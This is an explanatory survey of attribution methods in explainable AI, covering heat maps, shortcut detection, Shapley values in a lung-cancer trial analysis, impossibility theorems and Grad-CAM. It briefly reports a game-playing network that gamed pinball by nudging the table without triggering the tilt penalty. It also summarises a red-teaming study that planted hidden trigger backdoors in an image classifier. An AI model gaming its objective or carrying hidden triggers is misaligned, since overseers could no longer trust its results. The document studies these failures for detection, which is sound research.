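The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 1 and its inputs contribute 3 and −2.9. The sum is only 0.1, so the inputs receive 30 and −29. There are two common remedies:

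- LRP-ε moves the sum away from zero by a constant ε. With ε = 1, the inputs get about 2.73 and −2.64. The scores are moderate again, but they add up to 0.09 and the rest of the relevance has disappeared.
- LRP-αβ shares out the positive and negative contributions separately. With the usual setting, the positive inputs share twice the relevance and the negative inputs share minus once the relevance. Here that gives 2 and −1, which add up to 1.

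For the Fisher vector classifier, Bach and colleagues divided the score among the numbers in the list, then among the small patches behind each number, and then spread each patch's share evenly over its pixels, which is why the maps are blurry. They used LRP-ε with ε = 100 because it did best on a version of the deletion test from the previous section, although it breaks the rule that none of the score is lost.

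### Removing the tag and adding it to a car

The heat map suggested that the classifier was using the tag, and Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. They also placed a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier correctly classified this picture as not a horse, but classified it as a horse when they added the tag.

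Looking through thousands of heat maps by hand is slow, so the team also automated part of the search. Their procedure SpRAy shrinks the heat maps to a common size and groups similar ones. For the horse pictures, it found four groups: horses with riders, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and hurdles and other surroundings of riding events.

SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the neural network, which had looked sound when the team inspected the maps of all 20 classes by eye. The network needed square pictures, so the team had filled the margins by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane pictures the filling was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the filling method strongly affected the network's output.

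In another experiment, the heat maps of a network playing a pinball video game did not highlight the flippers. The network scored by nudging the table so that the ball repeatedly passed over the same switch, without triggering the tilt penalty.

### Cats, dogs and a watermark

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked whether a heat map highlights a watermark because the network has learned to rely on it or because a watermark stands out. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In the confounded version, a translucent logo with text appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the balanced version it appeared on half of each, and in the third it appeared on none. For each version they trained 25 small convolutional networks, a standard design for images. They split the data in five different ways and trained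 networks from five random starting points on each split.

The table gives the networks' AUROC, which is the chance that a random dog picture gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Watermarks in training | Tested on confounded pictures | Tested on balanced pictures | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
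| None | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks trained on confounded pictures did best when the watermark was still correlated with dogs and much worse when it was not, so they had clearly learned the shortcut. The networks trained on balanced pictures did about equally well on all three tests.

Clark and colleagues then computed heat maps for every test picture with and without the watermark. They used integrated gradients, both versions of LRP, deconvolution (a forerunner of guided backpropagation) and Gradient SHAP, which approximates the Shapley values that the next section explains. For each map they divided the average score of the watermark's pixels, ignoring signs, by the average score of all pixels. A ratio of 2 means that the watermark's pixels got twice the average. These are the mean ratios for cat pictures with the watermark:

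| Method | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermarks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

Without the watermark, the ratio for the same pixels was between 0.99 and 1.24. An edge detector alone gave 1.79 for the pictures with the watermark. The highest ratios came from networks whose training pictures had no watermarks.

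The team calculated R², the share of the variation in the ratios that one factor accounts for. The watermark's presence in the test picture accounted for 45% to 67%, depending on the method, while whether training had been confounded or balanced accounted for only 2% to 3%. Including the networks that had never seen a watermark raised the share due to training to between 8% and 31%. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect how much a feature stands out in the test picture, but accept that what the network learned and how new the feature is to it may also play a part.

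The figure of 2% to 3% understates the effect of training. It comes from pictures with and without the watermark taken together, so the total variation includes the very large effect of the watermark. Among the watermarked pictures alone, the published means and standard errors imply that whether training was confounded or balanced accounts for roughly 20% of the variation for LRP-αβ and 11% for integrated gradients. The maps therefore contain some information about the shortcut, but someone without a second network for comparison couldn't tell whether a ratio of 1.9 was a sign of a shortcut or the usual effect of a watermark.

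Ignoring the signs of the scores may also have hidden information, as it did in the randomisation test. If a network had learned to associate the watermark with dogs, the watermark should get mostly positive scores for "dog", but the ratio doesn't distinguish positive scores from negative ones.

A further experiment reversed the colour encoding, so that 0 meant brightest and 1 meant darkest. The pictures contained the same information, and new networks classified them equally well. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the bright watermark now lowered the ratio. These methods tend to give low scores to inputs near zero, for the same reason that gradient times input cannot highlight a black ball. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark an above-average score.

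The team found a similar pattern with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, where the shortcut was the picture's overall brightness. Every method except deconvolution gave lightness higher scores in brighter pictures, regardless of what the networks had learned.

The study tested one type of small network and used each method's default settings. It does not show how the scores for the cats and dogs compared with those for the watermark.

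### An input that helps without being informative

A heat map might mark the watermark in the balanced version for another reason, even if the map is accurate. Half of the pictures have a logo over part of the scene, and a good network might detect the logo in order to subtract it. An input that helps a model in this way, but carries no information about the answer by itself, is called a suppressor variable.

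Let y be the answer, either 1 or −1, and let n be noise unrelated to it. The model sees two inputs:

x₁ = y + n
x₂ = n

The best predictor is x₁ − x₂, which equals y exactly. It has to use x₂, even though x₂ is pure noise and can't predict y on its own. If y = −1 and n = 3, then x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3 and the output is 2 − 3 = −1. Measured from a baseline of zero, x₁ contributes 2 and x₂ contributes −3, so the uninformative input gets the score that is larger in magnitude.

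Researchers disagree about whether that score is an error. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines an important feature as one that is statistically related to the answer. By this definition x₂ should get zero, but many popular methods give it a nonzero score. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives the same failure mathematically for several methods, and adds that keeping only the highest-ranked features usually doesn't fix it. The argument for the definition is that people read the scores this way. For example, a doctor will assume that a region marked on a scan has something to do with the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a protected attribute, such as sex. A high score may mean that the model discriminates, or that it uses the attribute to remove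 its influence from other inputs.

The opposite view follows from the definition of faithfulness in the first section. Setting x₂ to zero changes the output from −1 to 2, and the model gives the wrong answer. An explanation that gave x₂ a score of zero would therefore misdescribe the model. On this view, the nonzero score is correct, and the mistake is to conclude from it that x₂ is related to y.

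The second view seems right about what an attribution method can do. A method that uses only the model and one input cannot determine how x₂ relates to y in the data. But the first group is right that a high score alone is poor evidence of a shortcut. Clark and colleagues warn that "correcting" a model that uses a watermark only to subtract it could make the model worse. They suggest testing separately whether the feature is related to the answer. For a copyright tag, one can count how often it appears in each class.

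The same distinction weakens part of the 2026 result. The AUROC of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.898 on clean pictures to 0.847 on confounded ones, so the watermark did affect their outputs. A map that marks the watermark may therefore be partly right about those networks, even though they had learned nothing about watermarks. Checking how accurate each map is would require comparing it with the change in that picture's score when the watermark is added, which the ratio does not include.

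### What remains of the horse finding

The finding that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag still stands, because it never depended on the heat map alone. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the classifier missed the horse, and when they added the tag to a picture of a car, it classified the car as a horse. Those results would hold however the tag had first been noticed. The published tests used individual pictures, so they don't show how often the tag decided the answer, but the average heat map for the horse class also had its highest scores in the corner where the tag appeared.

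The 2026 experiments undermine a more general lesson people drew from the case, that a bright watermark in a heat map reveals a shortcut. In the heat maps of the cat and dog pictures, the watermark was bright whether or not there was a shortcut. If the Fisher vector classifier had ignored the tag, its map might conceivably have marked the tag anyway, and only the edited pictures could have shown that the classifier was ignoring it.

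Some of the 2019 evidence is hard to explain by visual prominence alone. The neural network's map of the same horse picture did not mark the tag, though the tag was just as visible. The comparison is imperfect because the team used different LRP rules for the two classifiers. The plain blue margins around the aeroplanes had no edges to make them stand out, and changing them did alter the network's output. The pinball flippers move on the screen, yet they got almost no relevance. A heat map can therefore be a useful starting point, provided that someone then tests what it suggests by experiment.

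### Tests with planted cues

Researchers can measure how well heat maps find shortcuts by planting a cue themselves. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) used this approach and found that some methods were more prone than others to mark features that did not matter. It is difficult to ensure that the network uses the planted cue, because if the original object also predicts the label, the network may rely on either.

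Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solved this by giving photographs of two similar bird species random new labels. They then altered only the pictures with one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark, blurring a region or shifting its colours. The birds no longer predicted the labels, so a network could beat guessing only by using the alteration. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. Nearly all of the heat map's total score should then fall in the altered region, but none of the five methods achieved this consistently. The best, SHAP, put an average of 69% of the score there, in regions that covered 40% of the picture.

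The maps were often better at showing that a watermark was present than at showing that its absence had decided the answer. If a network answers with one species when it detects a watermark and the other when it does not, a map has little to highlight in a picture without one. Most methods also did not highlight the watermark more strongly as a network came to depend on it during training.

The same team tested attention weights. Some language networks use these numbers to weight each word, and many people read them as explanations. The team gave beer reviews random labels and changed every article to "the" in one class and "a" in the other. Because the labels were random, the network could reach its accuracy of over 97% only by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words but got only 8.6% of the attention. Zhou and colleagues advise developers to do a "dry run" first by training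 a model that must use a known cue and checking that their chosen method finds it.

In practice the user doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the pictures of one class, and checked that adding the cue to other pictures switched the network's answer to that class more than 85% of the time. In the normal networks they trained for comparison, the figure was below 10%.

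The table compares heat maps for networks that estimate age from hand X-rays with an ideal map that marks only the tag. It gives their similarity as SSIM, where 1 means identical.

| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Does not rely on it | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The maps marked the tag when the network used it, but they also marked it to a considerable extent when the network did not. This agrees with the later result for cats and dogs. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

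A user who has only X-rays without the tag would have to notice something odd in the maps for those X-rays. On these X-rays, the guided backpropagation maps of the two kinds of network were very similar (0.75). The other three methods gave lower similarities, between 0.35 and 0.39, but two networks' maps can differ for many reasons, and the difference does not point to a missing tag.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). When the classifier relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 among people who saw no explanation and 3 among those who saw SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the researchers had warned them about such cues. Only people who had been warned and used TCAV, which tests a network's sensitivity to a concept that the user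 names in advance, rejected the classifier, with a median rating of 2. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation when the cue is unknown, and concludes that some of them may be effective.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, trained an ImageNet network to follow 12 hidden rules, each linking a trigger to a wrong label. A smiley emoji pasted anywhere in a picture made the network label it "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time, and a fork already in the scene made it choose "cicada" 30.8% of the time. Other triggers changed the style of the whole picture, such as by giving it the texture of jaguar fur. The team ran 16 attribution methods on pictures with a pasted trigger and compared each map with the trigger's position. Most of the methods did not reliably locate the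 trigger better than an edge detector did.

A heat map can mark only what is in the picture, so it can reveal a trigger only to a user who already has a picture containing it. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested nine methods that need no example of the trigger and instead build or assemble pictures to make the network give a chosen label. They showed the results to 1,000 people, who had to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. People chose correctly no more than 50% of the time overall with any method, and no method worked for triggers that changed a picture's style. Real faults may be harder to find than these planted triggers, which networks tend to learn unusually strongly.

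## Shapley values in a clinical-trial analysis

Most models that score loans or predict illness take a table of data, so their explanations come as a number for each column instead of a heat map. The Shapley value is one of the most widely used. Liu, Rizzo and colleagues used Shapley values in *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI* (2021) to find which entry rules lung-cancer trials could drop. They took a value near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the measured benefit of the treatment. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues cite this as an example of a common kind of inference and prove that such inferences can fail.

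According to Stanford HAI's *AI Expands the Reach of Clinical Trials* (2021), eight in ten patients with advanced non-small cell lung cancer did not qualify for drug trials, and some trials had simply copied their criteria from earlier ones. To address this, Liu's team wrote a program called Trial Pathfinder and ran it on the health records of 61,094 patients. Given a set of criteria, the program selects the patients who would have qualified and compares those who received the trial's treatment with those who received the alternative. It then calculates a hazard ratio, which is the death rate in the first group divided by the death rate in the second.

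Several common criteria had "minimal effect", and looser rules would have doubled the number of eligible patients. *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* reports that the hazard ratio was also 0.05 lower on average with the looser rules, so the treatments looked slightly better.

### Dividing a result among its causes

Shapley values come from a 1953 paper on game theory, which asks how players who cooperate should divide their winnings. Let v(S) be the result when only the players in the set S take part. The players join one at a time, and each player's Shapley value is the average change in the result when that player joins, taken over every possible order. For player i out of n players,

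φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

Suppose two players earn 20 if both take part, 10 if only player 1 does, and nothing otherwise.

| Order of joining | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds |
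|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2, then 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 15 | 5 |

The values 15 and 5 add up to the full 20. Player 2 earns nothing alone but gets 5 because it adds 10 when it joins player 1.

In Trial Pathfinder, the players are the eligibility criteria and v(S) is the hazard ratio among patients who meet the criteria in S. A negative Shapley value means that a criterion lowers the hazard ratio on average, which makes the treatment look better.

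### SHAP and the problem of absent features

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses the same formula to explain the output of a model. The players are now the input features, and v(S) is the output when the model knows only the features in S. But a model that expects twenty numbers can't run on twelve, so SHAP has to fill in the other eight. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes three common ways to do so:

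- use fixed reference values, such as zeros
- draw values from the data at random, ignoring the known features (the marginal version)
- draw values only from cases that match the known features (the conditional version)

The marginal and conditional versions agree only if the features are independent. Suppose a lender has each applicant's salary from a payslip and again from a tax return. The two always match, and half of the applicants have a high salary (1) and half a low one (0). The model's score is simply the payslip salary, and it ignores the tax return. For an applicant with a high salary, the calculation goes as follows:

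| | Marginal version | Conditional version |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither salary known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output with only the payslip known | 1 | 1 |
| Output with only the tax return known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output with both known | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of the payslip | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value of the tax return | 0 | 0.25 |

The conditional version gives half of the credit to a feature that the model never uses, because the tax return is enough to predict the payslip. The marginal version correctly gives that feature no credit, but it has to run the model on applicants whose two salaries differ, and no such applicants exist. A more complicated model might behave strangely on them, as image classifiers do on photographs with deleted pixels. The choice resembles the one over suppressor variables, because the marginal version describes the model, while the conditional version also describes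 relationships in the data.

Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, since 20 features have more than a million subsets. A common shortcut, KernelSHAP, samples the subsets and estimates the values with a weighted linear regression.

### LIME, a straight line fitted nearby

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, also uses a regression but asks a different question. It creates many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the answers, giving more weight to copies that are close to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. In the general form that Deng and colleagues give, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises

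error of g in imitating f near x + penalty for the complexity of g

The result depends on how wide a range of inputs counts as "near". For the model f(x) = x³ and an input of 1, a line fitted to the points 0.9, 1 and 1.1 has a slope of 3.01, while a line fitted to 0, 1 and 2 has a slope of 4. Both slopes are correct, but they describe neighbourhoods of different sizes.

### Equal scores for models that do opposite things

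The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its output for the baseline, or its average output if the baseline is a collection of cases. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

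Models with a single feature show what goes wrong. With one feature, completeness alone fixes the score, which has to be the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Take a baseline of 0, an input of 1 and three models:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| g(x) = 3x − 2x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| h(x) = 4x(1 − x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

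The models f and g get the same positive score, but a small increase in x raises f and lowers g, so someone who reads the score as advice to increase x would be wrong about g. The model h gets a score of zero, which many users would read as "this feature doesn't matter", although h is the steepest of the three at that point. The same problem occurs in models that sum terms for many features, because linearity means each feature is scored in this way.

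The general proof uses the same idea. The score depends partly on the model's output at the baseline, which lies outside a small window around the input. One can therefore fix any behaviour for the model inside the window and still obtain any score by changing the model outside it. So a model that rises near the input and one that falls there can have identical scores.

Bilodeau and colleagues express the consequence as a hypothesis test. A user sees only the scores and has to decide whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. Suppose that on seeing a score of 1, the user answers "falls" with probability p. The user is then right about g with probability p and right about f with probability 1 − p, and these always add up to 1. A coin toss achieves the same total. In their notation, specificity is the chance of a correct answer for the worst rising model and sensitivity is the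 chance for the worst falling model, and the theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

for any rule the user might follow.

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the inputs vary continuously near the case in question and some of the baseline lies outside the window. The second is that the family of possible models includes the bent ones, which is true of ReLU networks of reasonable size but not of linear models. If the user knows the model is linear, the scores do reveal its behaviour.

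The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show how often a typical model would mislead anyone. Bilodeau and colleagues address this question with families of very simple models, such as f(x) = ax² − x, where a is a random number from the standard bell curve. For an input of 1 and a baseline collection whose values average 0 and whose squares average 0.6, the score is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time. They prove that, for families of this kind, the sign of the score is wrong at least a quarter of the time.

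### Tests on trained networks

Networks trained on real data might still behave better than the theory requires, so the team trained ten networks on each of five tables of data and three collections of small images. For 20 test cases per collection, they raised and lowered one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then checked whether they could tell from the attribution scores if raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output reacted more strongly to that feature than to 80% of features.

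SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, but they also failed in many cases. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

The questions favour the local methods, as Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge, because they concern the model's behaviour near the input. A gradient or a LIME coefficient describes that behaviour, whereas SHAP compares the input with cases that may be far away. The image result is also less damning than it looks, because the test treated every pixel as a feature. Changing one pixel seldom affects a classifier much, so there was little for any method to detect. But people do use SHAP for these questions, and Bilodeau and colleagues cite work that uses it to choose which features to adjust to make outcomes fairer.

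Their remedy is to test the model directly. To see the effect of a 5% change in a feature, a user can change it by various amounts up to 5% and look at the outputs. If the model's output can't change faster than its input, a dozen random trials will catch a change of more than 1% in the output at least nine times out of ten, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, the team estimates roughly 20,000 runs, which is feasible for a small network but takes a lot of computation for a large one.

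### Did the trial criteria really have no effect?

In the passage that Bilodeau and colleagues quote, Liu's team concluded that criteria with near-zero Shapley values "had no effect on the hazard ratio". The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because it assumes continuous inputs and a criterion is either in force or not. The inference can fail anyway. Suppose a trial has two criteria, A and B, with these hazard ratios:

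| Criteria in force | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 |
| Only A | 0.90 |
| Only B | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.80 |

Criterion A raises the hazard ratio by 0.10 if it comes first and lowers it by 0.10 if it comes after B. Its Shapley value is therefore zero, and so is B's. Yet dropping A from a trial that uses both criteria would raise the hazard ratio from 0.80 to 0.90.

Nothing suggests that large effects cancelled out in the lung-cancer data. *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients* (2025) describes the finding as little variation in the hazard ratio across combinations of criteria. If the ratio hardly varied, there were no large effects to cancel, and the conclusion is right. The evidence would then be the narrow spread of the hazard ratios, which can't be inferred from a near-zero average.

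The overall recommendation is better supported than the conclusions about single criteria. The average fall of 0.05 in the hazard ratio was calculated with the looser rules in place, which is the kind of direct query that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Stanford HAI also reports a separate comparison of 22 earlier cancer trials, in which about the same share of patients withdrew because of side effects whether the criteria were strict or loose. Direct queries about single criteria would also have needed little computation. A trial with 18 criteria has 262,144 possible combinations, but testing the effect of dropping each criterion from the full set takes only 18 extra calculations.

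A larger weakness is the hazard ratio itself. *Evaluating the robustness of an AI pathfinder application on eligibility criteria* (2024), a study funded by the drug company Sanofi, applied a revised version of the method to nine past trials for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, using two American databases of health records. Here the hazard ratio measured the disease getting worse or the patient dying. The study drew 1,000 random resamples of the patients to see how much each Shapley value varied. It marked a criterion for removal or relaxation if its value was at least −0.01 and it excluded at least 5% of patients. These are the results for four of the trials in one database, Flatiron Health:

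| Trial | Hazard ratio in the actual trial | In the records, original criteria | In the records, relaxed criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASTOR | 0.39 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| POLLUX | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| NIMBUS | 0.48 | 1.22 | 0.91 |
| APOLLO | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

In CASTOR, the treatment cut the rate of worsening or death by more than half, but the records show no benefit. The study reports that the records agreed with the trials on efficacy for only three of the nine trials in Flatiron Health and one in the other database, Optum. Shapley values divide up differences in the treatment effect estimated from the records, so they can't be more reliable than that estimate.

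Across the nine trials, relaxing the criteria lowered the hazard ratio in the Flatiron Health database by an average of 0.12. Part of that fall may be due to chance, because the study used the same patients to choose the criteria and measure the result. Records from the Optum database supported dropping the exclusion of patients with HIV in five of eight trials, but the Flatiron records, which had more gaps in patients' medical histories, were inconclusive. Reviews such as *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* still cite Trial Pathfinder as support for relaxing criteria without loss of safety or statistical strength.

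### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Many users reduce the scores to a ranking of the most important features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no such ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once if features are strongly correlated. A faithful ranking places a feature higher if the model relies on it more. A stable ranking stays the same when the model is retrained from a different random start. A complete ranking orders every pair of features without ties; "complete" does not refer here to scores adding up.

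Say that a lender's data contain income and debt-to-income ratio, which are closely related. The argument is short:

1. Since either feature can largely stand in for the other, there are two equally good models, one that relies more on income and one that relies more on the ratio.
2. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say income.
3. A stable ranking is the same for both models, so income also comes first for the model that relies more on the ratio.
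4. That ranking is unfaithful to that model. Putting the ratio first would be unfaithful to the other one.

The proof applies to any measure of importance and doesn't mention Shapley values. Caraker and colleagues don't blame SHAP for the problem, since its scores are correct for each individual model. Their summary of the earlier theorem is less accurate. They describe it as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but SHAP has both. Bilodeau and colleagues prove only that having both doesn't help a user predict the model's behaviour.

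If two features are perfectly interchangeable, retraining reverses their order of importance half of the time. The team measured 48% for a pair of features in a well-known breast-cancer dataset, and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their formula for gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees one after another, is much less accurate than this prediction of one half. It gives the ratio of two correlated features' importance as 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation. The table compares the formula with the ratios they measured by counting how often the trees used each feature.

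| Correlation | Formula | Trees with one split | Trees three levels deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 |

At a correlation of 0.95, the formula's prediction is almost five times too high for the simplest trees and almost eight times too high for the deeper ones. Caraker and colleagues give a corrected formula and describe all such figures as order-of-magnitude predictions. The impossibility proof doesn't depend on these figures.

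Their solution is to train 25 or more models, average the importance scores and report a tie where the average shows no clear difference, which gives up completeness. This suits a researcher who wants to know which features matter for predicting a disease, because the answer shouldn't depend on a random seed. It suits a refused loan applicant less well, because the decision came from one model, and an average over 25 may not explain that model's output. For the applicant it makes more sense to give up stability, since two models that rely on different features ought to have different explanations.

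### When the methods disagree

Even for a single model and a single prediction, different methods may give different explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees counted it as a disagreement if the methods named different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not if only the numbers differed.

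The team devised measures based on these complaints and used them to compare six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. One of the simplest measures is feature agreement, the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. If one method's top three features are age, income and debt, and another's are age, debt and postcode, their feature agreement is 2/3.

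On COMPAS, a dataset of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each, 10 of the 15 pairs of attribution methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. On news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same positions. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when they scored whole regions (a rank correlation of 0.90), but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, barely agreed (0.001).

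Some of these measures need to be compared with chance. For COMPAS, the team looked at the top five of only seven features. Two lists of five drawn at random from seven share 71% of their entries on average, so a feature agreement of 0.7 on that dataset would be no better than chance.

Other disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. On COMPAS, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The lender's model from the first section shows why. Its gradient, (3, −2), ranks income first, with a positive sign. The applicant's contributions relative to the average applicant, −3 for income and −6 for debt, rank debt first and give income a negative sign. Both explanations are correct, because the gradient describes the effect of a small rise in income, while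 the contributions explain why the applicant's score is below average.

Practitioners mostly don't settle disagreements this way. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them from universities, pairs of conflicting explanations for COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP most often, in 66.7% of the disagreements in which it appeared, and gradient times input least often, in 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave were that a method had better theory behind it or was more recent, another third were that the explanation matched their intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP are the usual tools for tabular data.

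A match with intuition is evidence that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful. The theory behind KernelSHAP includes the two properties in the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues. Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them and two tried to measure faithfulness. The paper's most striking figure, that 86% relied on arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, combines the first two groups and represents 12 people.

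*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This may spare users some confusion, but it changes the model, and two methods that agree can still both be wrong. Earlier research cited by Krishna and colleagues shows that people can also deliberately manipulate explanations of this kind, so a reassuring explanation does not prove that a model is sound.

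### What Shapley values do answer

The main argument for Shapley values, as Deng and colleagues point out, is that no other way of dividing a result satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. The usual conditions are that the shares add up to the whole, players who always contribute equally get equal shares, a player who never changes the result gets nothing, and a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of that player's shares in each. Once someone accepts these conditions and decides what "absent" means, the shares are fully determined. LIME, by comparison, leaves the user to choose the size of the neighbourhood.

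These conditions concern fair division, so Shapley values are well suited to questions about dividing a total, such as "This applicant's score is 9 points below average; how much of that is due to income and how much to debt?" If the model has no interactions between features, the answer is also exact, because each feature's marginal SHAP value is its own term in the model minus that term's average. For a linear model, one can also use this value to work out how the model's output would change if the feature changed.

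For any model, the marginal version always gives a score of zero to a feature that the model ignores, so a score clearly different from zero proves that the model uses the feature somewhere. Inferring from a zero score that the model ignores a feature can be wrong, as it is for h(x) = 4x(1 − x) and for the two trial criteria.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* goes further and argues that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because this amounts to asking which conditions one prefers. It proposes a ten-item checklist so that anyone who publishes attribution scores also states the baseline and other assumptions behind them. This is sensible, but it doesn't help a user whose question has a definite answer regardless of which conditions one prefers, such as whether the loan score rises when income rises.

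Averaging a lung-cancer criterion's effect on the hazard ratio over all combinations of the other criteria may well be useful to a regulator writing guidance for many future trials, each with its own mix of criteria. But the designers of a single trial already know their other criteria, so they can calculate the hazard ratio with and without the one they are thinking of dropping.

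## Heat maps for chest X-rays

Researchers can compare a heat map of a chest X-ray with a radiologist's outline of the diseased area. The maps also reach people who act on them. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) note in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* that many large vendors of chest X-ray software mark the suspected disease on the image. A common method for making such maps is *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), which was designed for any image network with convolutional layers.

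### How Grad-CAM works

A convolutional layer slides small filters over the picture. Each filter produces a channel, which is a grid of activations that records how strongly the filter's pattern is present at each position. Early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, and later ones to more complex patterns. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, because its channels respond to things like parts of objects and still keep track of where they are. The method has five steps:

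1. Run the image through the network and keep the activations Aᵏ of every channel k in the last convolutional layer.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score y with respect to each of these activations.
3. Average the gradients within each channel to get the channel's weight, αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, where Z is the number of positions in the grid.
4. Multiply each channel by its weight, add up the channels and replace negative results with zero: map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).
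5. Enlarge the map to the size of the image, with smooth transitions between the grid points.

Take a layer with two channels of four positions each, and suppose that the average gradients are 0.5 and −1.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Channel 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 × channel 1 − 1 × channel 2 | 2 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM map | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

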